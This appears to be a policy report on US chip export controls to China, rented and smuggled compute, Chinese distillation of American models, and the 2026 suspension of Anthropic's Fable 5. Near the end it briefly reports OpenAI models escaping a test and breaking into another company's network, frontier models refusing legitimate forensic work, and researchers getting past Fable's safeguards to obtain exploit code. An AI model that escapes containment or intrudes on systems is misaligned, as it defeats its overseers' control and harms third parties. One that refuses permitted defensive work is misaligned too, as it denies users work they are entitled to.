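Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the proceeds, and approved sales of a much stronger chip. It then moved to stop Chinese companies from renting the strongest chips abroad. Officials defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, and the restrictions as a way to protect the American lead in compute. Meanwhile, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips Washington had approved.

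### The H20 ban and the end of the Diffusion Rule

In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, indefinitely, to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit just under Biden's export limits, and China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts these imports as the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing power, so that is nearly 1.5 million H20s.

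Smugglers benefited from the ban. The Financial Times reported that they sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China between April and July. The most popular was the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is about 15 times as powerful as the H20 by BIS's measure.

In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries in its lower tiers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS promised a new regime without deciding what it would contain, and companies waited 18 months for it.

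During those months it was unclear whether Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence to send such chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it had not said whether this covered chips sent to a Malaysian data centre that rented computing power to a Chinese company. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by trade lawyers in the National Law Review, explains that such rentals appeared to be lawful. Demand therefore moved to neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips.

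### Selling the H20 and then the H200

In July 2025 the administration agreed to license the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales, which was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

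Few Chinese companies bought the H20. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials then restricted imports. Nvidia told investors that it had sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October.

Trump went further on 8 December, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25%. He promised that this would support American jobs and manufacturing without weakening national security, and he did not allow sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. BIS scores the H200's processing performance at 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20.

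BIS wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026. Instead of presuming that it would refuse a licence, it would now consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips on its merits. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on Chinese computing power, lists three conditions:

- The exporter shows that the sale does not come at the expense of American buyers.
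- The Chinese customer sets up procedures for complying with export rules.
- The chips undergo independent testing in the United States.

The last condition also helps the government collect the 25% charge. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them in America means importing them, and the government can charge a tariff on imports. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes the charge as an import tariff.

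Beijing continued to discourage purchases, though it made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), based on checks with suppliers, still called successful H200 shipments into China "highly uncertain". Late in the year, the Hindustan Times reported that China had effectively blocked the H200 and that many of the chips were said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

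### Dependence or denial

David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the case for selling by applying the argument about switching costs to China itself. In their view, a ban gives Huawei a protected market, with the income and feedback it needs to improve, while sales leave China dependent on a supplier that Washington can influence. Huang, whose company gains if people believe him, has also said that China is "right behind us" in chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disputes this, pointing out that China's top developers still rely mostly on Nvidia and that a shortage of chipmaking equipment makes large-scale production costly.

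Opponents of the sales regard compute as the one clear American advantage. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. These assumptions are very generous to Huawei, since the 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. David Feith of the Hudson Institute adds that Huawei's newest chip in 2026 still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

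The disagreement is mostly about whether an H200 sold to a Chinese company replaces a Huawei chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that it does not, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and Beijing will reserve some buyers for Huawei anyway. If so, each sale adds to China's total compute. IFP estimated that large sales could shrink the American advantage in newly made compute from at least 21 times to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Sacks and Huang's argument would be much stronger if Huawei had spare capacity and lacked only customers.

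Most evidence suggests that Huawei's supply of AI chips is limited. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could produce tens of millions a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. But BIS cut off China's access to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and Epoch AI considers the memory shortage the main obstacle to higher output. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to fill the gap, has begun making a type of memory that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of what it produces is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

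*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, objects to the use of national totals. It argues that China does not need as many chips as the United States, only enough in one place for one laboratory to match an American training run, and that it probably has them. This is a fair criticism of the ratios above, though a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users.

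### What Beijing's refusals showed

Selling chips to make China dependent on them works only if Chinese companies buy them, and Beijing twice discouraged its companies from doing so. American policy gave it good reasons. Washington had banned H20 sales and allowed them again within four months, and a cabinet member had said publicly that the sales were meant to create addiction. The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal that the supply of American chips could be cut off at any time. It adds that by January 2026 Beijing had already committed the money to build its own.

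On 19 November 2026, a disclosure from the House of Representatives showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The companies evidently wanted Nvidia's chips badly, so government pressure explains the small number of orders inside China better than the quality of Huawei's alternatives does.

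Chinese developers already depended on American chips, as Sacks wanted. Of 22 notable models they had built by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), a report on smuggling in the Mexican business magazine *Expansión*. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or smuggling.

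Renting chips abroad came closest to what the advocates of dependence had described. Chinese developers built their models on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia was paid, and the chips stayed in countries where Washington had influence. A government can also cut off access to rented chips, which it cannot do with chips already in Shenzhen. But cutting off access gives Chinese developers a strong reason to move to Huawei, so Washington can probably use this leverage only once.

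Because of the refusals, the H200 decision added much less to Chinese compute than IFP had feared. But Beijing was responsible for that, so it does not vindicate the case for denial either. And as long as Chinese companies could rent better chips in nearby countries, American controls on shipments to China denied them fairly little.

### How much China rented and smuggled

Nobody publishes these figures, so analysts have to build them up from fragments. They usually convert different chips into the equivalent number of H100s.

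Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. Its 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers approached the number from two directions:

1. *Chips leaving legal channels.* They listed every alleged diversion in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of this: servers from the American company Supermicro, and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The researchers then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for cases that nobody had caught. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000.
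2. *Chips on sale in China.* They multiplied the number of known dealers by the quantity each probably sold, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave about 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25%, which means multiplying the known cases by four. At 10% the multiplier is ten, and at 80% it is 1.25. The second method relies on journalists' interviews with dealers, who may boast. The two methods' results overlap, which lends them some support, although some of the same cases appear in both.

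Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference if smugglers declared the goods honestly only on arrival in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. The data cover only one route, and trade statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

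IFP estimated the compute available to Chinese companies in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about one million rented abroad. According to the Hindustan Times, IFP attributed nearly a quarter of the total to renting and another fifth to smuggling. The smuggling share is weak evidence because IFP assumed that smugglers would obtain 4% of the chips American companies planned to make that year, or 276,000. IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if Washington did nothing.

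ChinaTalk estimated a similar share for renting, roughly a fifth, as of November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, so these numbers can change a lot when the method changes. Rented chips made up a third of China's compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the kind frontier training requires, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The rented share is higher in these clusters because foreign data centres are much larger than the clusters China builds with its own chips.

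ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual sites and found that 94% of the overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants was at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The basic quota in the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia about 50,000 over three years.

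### The rule of 16 November 2026

The remote access rule came after months of delay and a scandal. In early November, press reports alleged that Megaspeed had supplied Chinese customers with American compute and that one of its executives, who had personal ties to Huang, was suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. They also alleged that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. No court has ruled on these claims, and Sacks and Elon Musk have cast doubt on the spying allegation. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month under pressure from Trump.

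The affair weakened the officials who had been holding the rule back. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, calls the result a coup by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent against the Commerce Department. BIS, part of Commerce, announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A week later, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List.

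BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that rented compute could help China train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It describes the new licences as a logical extension of the old ones, since a Chinese company barred from buying a chip should not be able to use thousands of them over the internet. The rule took effect on 19 November.

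| Who needs a licence | Who is exempt |
|---|---|
| Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power | Data centres that only run "commercial recommender systems" for them, if the supplier reports it |
| Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use | Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports monthly |
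| Anyone sending advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates | Transactions that involve only pre-approved entities |

The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), lists the requirement for the Emirates alongside the other five countries. BIS chose those five because of a high risk that chips would be diverted to China, and it may add more. Countries that already needed licences, including China, still do.

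The control on data centres applies everywhere outside the United States and covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The limit is a combined processing performance of 12 million, totalled across all such customers and across sites that work as one. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s or H200s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A data centre in Japan could therefore rent 200 B300s to Chinese customers without a licence, but not 250. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit.

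BIS made the rule hard to avoid on paper:

- **Changes of use.** A data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies after it has its chips needs a licence to do so, even if it did not import them itself.
- **Customers' customers.** Suppliers have to collect the data centre's own checks on who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.
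- **Intermediaries.** Renting to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one also counts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that supplying models to Chinese companies counts too.
- **American operators.** The exemption for American companies in the five countries does not extend to renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Amazon or Microsoft would need a licence as well if it rented more than the limit to Chinese companies from a site abroad.

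Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide each case individually and has not published its criteria. It also formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting model weights, and made it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

There are two large gaps. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, because a chip that stays in the United States is not an export. The exemption for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, could also cover a great deal. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance. BIS excludes systems that generate content from the exemption, but the same chips can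 run both kinds of system, so an inspector would have to find out which kind they were running.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over such sales. It now claims that the 2023 rule already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it has invited violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past deals "contestable".

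John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The H200, which is not among the most advanced, was then still for sale to China case by case.

### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

In early November, before the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. Afterwards, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi while working out who needed a licence.

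Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and that it would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Both companies, like ByteDance, are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are in a worse position, according to the Hindustan Times, because they lose money and must keep releasing new models to attract investors.

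By the start of December, it was too early to see any of this in the quality of Chinese models. ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of compute. It estimated that each 10% of rented compute that the rule actually blocks delays them by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title would therefore require the rule to block 50% to 60% of rented compute. ChinaTalk cautions that a delay in compute does not cause an equal delay in capability, because a follower can copy methods or distil a stronger model.

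The rule's weak point is enforcement. The department that critics accused of stalling must now grant the licences and inspect the data centres. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, expects middlemen to offer chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule covers both countries, so the middlemen would have to hide who the customer is. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had begun tracking the location of its chips. The tracking should make smuggling harder, but it does not show who is using a chip over the internet.

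### China's own chips

Huawei supplied a fifth of China's AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% by 2028, up from 40% in 2025. TrendForce expects them to reach about 90% of the high-end market in 2026. The two forecasts probably measure different things, and neither shows how much computing power China will have, because Chinese suppliers can hold 90% of a market that is severely short of chips if Beijing keeps Nvidia out.

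The physical evidence suggests that China is short of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American one, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of energy, so that is not the problem. Huawei has, however, moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

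Rhodium Group modelled what the two American policies would mean for the compute gap, measured as the compute installed in the United States divided by what Chinese companies can use:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent, but only through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
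| Enforce the controls strictly and withdraw H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every case, but by 2030 the size of its lead depends about as much on the success of Chinese chipmakers as on American policy. Huang's strongest point is that controls might move China from the weak case to the strong one. The model cannot test this because it treats chip production as independent of policy. Beijing's conduct is more informative, since it wanted its own chips long before the controls and still did when it could have bought the H20 and H200. Selling those chips would therefore do less to prevent China from developing its own.

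## Accusations of model copying and limits on access to American models, 2026

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by training its model on the answers of a stronger American one. In 2026 the US government began to treat such copying as a threat to national security. In June it also applied export controls to an American model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company had to switch it off for every customer in the world. Until then, the controls in force had mostly covered hardware, which customs officers can inspect more easily than model answers sent across borders as ordinary text.

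### What one model can learn from another

The simplest material for distillation is a question paired with the stronger model's answer, which the student model learns to imitate. Answers that include the working are more useful, because the student can learn a method that applies to other questions. When DeepSeek trained R1 by trial and error, it needed problems whose answers a computer could check. No program can check a legal memo that way, but a stronger model can grade the student's attempts, so the student can be trained on such tasks too.

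This saves compute because the student's developer can skip most of the search for good answers. The teacher's developer has already run the failed experiments, collected the human ratings and done the long training runs. It also takes relatively little text. Sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But the student has to be a fairly good model already, so its developer still has to do a large pre-training run or start from somebody else's open weights.

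Distillation is also a routine engineering technique. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in a 2015 paper cited in Toner's (2026) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. American developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is therefore about permission. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, and it does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

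### The companies' accusations

Three American developers made accusations of model copying in February 2026. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had improved its models through unauthorised distillation, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reported.

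Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such topics. Even 150,000 exchanges could matter, because a model can learn from another model's answers with few examples.

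Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming each company. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check it. The claims are specific enough that the accused companies could have rebutted them in detail if they were wrong. Fortune (2026) noted, though, that it is hard to say where standard industry practice begins.

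Anthropic was also defending its long-standing support for chip controls. It argued that people wrongly took the rapid progress of Chinese models as proof that the controls had failed, when much of that progress came from American models. This is plausible, though estimates of how many months of progress copying is worth vary a lot. Anthropic also claimed that distillation at scale needs advanced chips and so strengthens the case for controls. This argument is weaker, because the American model generates its answers on chips in American data centres, and training another model on a few billion tokens of those answers takes little computing power. The claim holds better for long trial-and-error training, in which the new model has to generate many attempts of its own.

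By early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. The three companies and Microsoft had founded the forum in 2023 to advance safety research.

### The government's accusations

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, gave the companies the government's backing. In a memorandum he accused entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He argued that foreign developers could then release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out safeguards, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The State Department named DeepSeek,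 Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable instructing its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

Kratsios promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, and develop good practices. Lawfare's contributors said they were "underwhelmed". *AI Distillation Attacks*, published by IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger measures, called for ways to hold the copiers accountable and for a policy on their access to advanced chips. Trump was due in Beijing the following month, which gave the administration a reason not to go further.

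On 15 April, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require officials to identify who was copying American models and publish a list, and would then allow them to impose sanctions. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed model to build or improve another, by getting round access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that prohibit it.

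That last condition gives private companies a good deal of power, because a foreign developer's legal risk would depend on what Anthropic or OpenAI had written in its terms of service, which the company could change at any time. The bill also covers only foreign copiers of American-owned models, so an American start-up that did the same thing would not be listed.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the White House accused the company of copying Fable. Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation but condemned covert, industrial distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This distinction would let Washington punish Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that many American start-ups use.

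Fable had been on general sale for about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June, withdrawn it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. Pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes longer than 18 days, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of K3's training.

### The advisory of 8 September

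The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, then published a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies named six companies and claimed they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024. The table draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

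| Company | Models it allegedly copied from | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Mainly GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Better customer service and agents in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 variants | Coding and agents in its Step 4 model |
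| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The claims about DeepSeek are somewhat inconsistent. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before nearly all the models on the agencies' list came out. Claude 3.7, for example, followed in February and GPT-5 in August. Only the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have been used for the original V3 and R1, though the others could have contributed to later updates.

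The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model in 2025, a billion tokens would cost $15,000, so even several billion would barely change DeepSeek's total. The objection makes sense only if the cost includes part of what American companies spent developing the teacher models, and nobody has proposed a way to calculate that share.

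The agencies wrote only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found that the advisory contained no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objected that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse service and have no way to know.

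### China's replies

China's Commerce Ministry first replied directly in July, after the accusation about Kimi K3. The introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible only if the ministry meant that Chinese companies had done nothing improper.

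China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims in the September advisory had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect the business interests of a few companies. It also called the geographic restrictions in some American user agreements unfair and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. The ministry did not answer any of the specific claims, and none of the six companies responded to reporters.

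The ministry's strongest-sounding argument was that American developers distil Chinese models too. But the developers of Chinese open models generally permit this. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use, while Anthropic forbids the distillation it accuses DeepSeek of. The ministry could have made a better charge of double standards over copyright, but did not. American companies trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking, and in 2025 OpenAI lobbied for looser copyright rules so that it could continue.

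### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

By then, American officials had begun to worry about what the models could do as well as who was copying them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and offered it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Mythos 5 followed in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

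The number of people with such skills used to limit how many serious attacks could happen at once, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model. The same ability helps defenders, but a hospital may take months to install a fix for a flaw that an attacker can exploit in hours. Officials seem to have shared this concern, since Trump responded by telling CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, traces the government's review of new models to the April announcement.

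Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of it concerns the government's own computers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies pool the software flaws they find and decide which to repair first. The section on new models resembles the order that Biden signed in 2023 and Trump cancelled, with some large differences:

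| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Above a threshold in a classified test of hacking ability |
| Who decides | Anyone can apply the number | The director of the NSA |
| What companies do | Must report training plans and safety tests | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get it |
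| Main risks | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | Cyber attacks |

Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of counting operations, but the test is secret, so a developer cannot tell in advance how its model will be judged. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part and that the order came with no new money. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

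### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users.

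The department used an "is informed" letter, in which it tells a single company that a particular product now needs a licence. Such a letter requires no new regulation and can take effect at once. The reference to foreigners inside the country comes from an older principle of export law, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

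Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said this was routine defensive work. It tested older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability to find flaws that they could get from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

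The government had a better case than that suggests. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a general way around Fable's safeguards. The model was three days old, so officials could not know whether the Amazon method was an isolated trick or the first sign of a larger weakness, and without its safeguards Fable had the abilities of Mythos. They still could have asked for a repair before cutting off every foreign user. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its head, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

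On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed over 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Bove. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its computing power for the testers' research.

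These promises go beyond the terms of the executive order. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after talks with the administration. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. That seems about right in practice, since a developer that has seen the government shut down a rival's product in one afternoon has a strong reason to cooperate.

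### Proposals for permanent controls

A company can export a model by sending its weights abroad, which gives the recipient a permanent copy, or by letting foreigners use a model that stays in an American data centre. Biden's Diffusion Rule covered only the weights. For the largest closed models, it presumed approval for close allies and refusal for everyone else, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary. The June letter went further by covering use without a transfer of weights, which China's draft controls of October 2026 leave unrestricted.

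Lawmakers have considered broader powers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. It covers American goods, software or technology whose use poses a serious risk, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The sponsors mainly had rented chips in mind, but "software" could well include models. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft would apply to Americans as well as foreigners, so it would be more a safety law than an export control.

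In its statement on the June order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process and technical standards. Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked for much the same in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) on 3 August.

The senators were mainly concerned that customers and allies would stop relying on American models if they could lose access without notice. The June order applied to friends and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. The order also undercut the administration's aim of getting the world to use American technology, because companies that build products on Fable need to know it will remain available.

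To comply with an order like this without shutting everything down, a company would have to check the nationality of its users and employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells clients to prepare for that burden. An engineer from Canada or India could then work at an AI company but not use its main product. American strategists have wanted to attract such people since the 2021 commission, and the senators asked the administration how it could lawfully restrict them at all.

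The senators also feared that Washington would push buyers towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once a customer has downloaded them. They noted that the share price of one Chinese developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order. That rise reflects investors' expectations and is not evidence that customers switched to Chinese models.

The other, more revealing example began in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. When that company investigated, American frontier models refused to help with much of the forensic work, so it used a Chinese model. The models' safeguards caused those refusals, not export controls. But the filter that Anthropic added to get Fable back makes such refusals more common.

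## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI, and how large the American lead is

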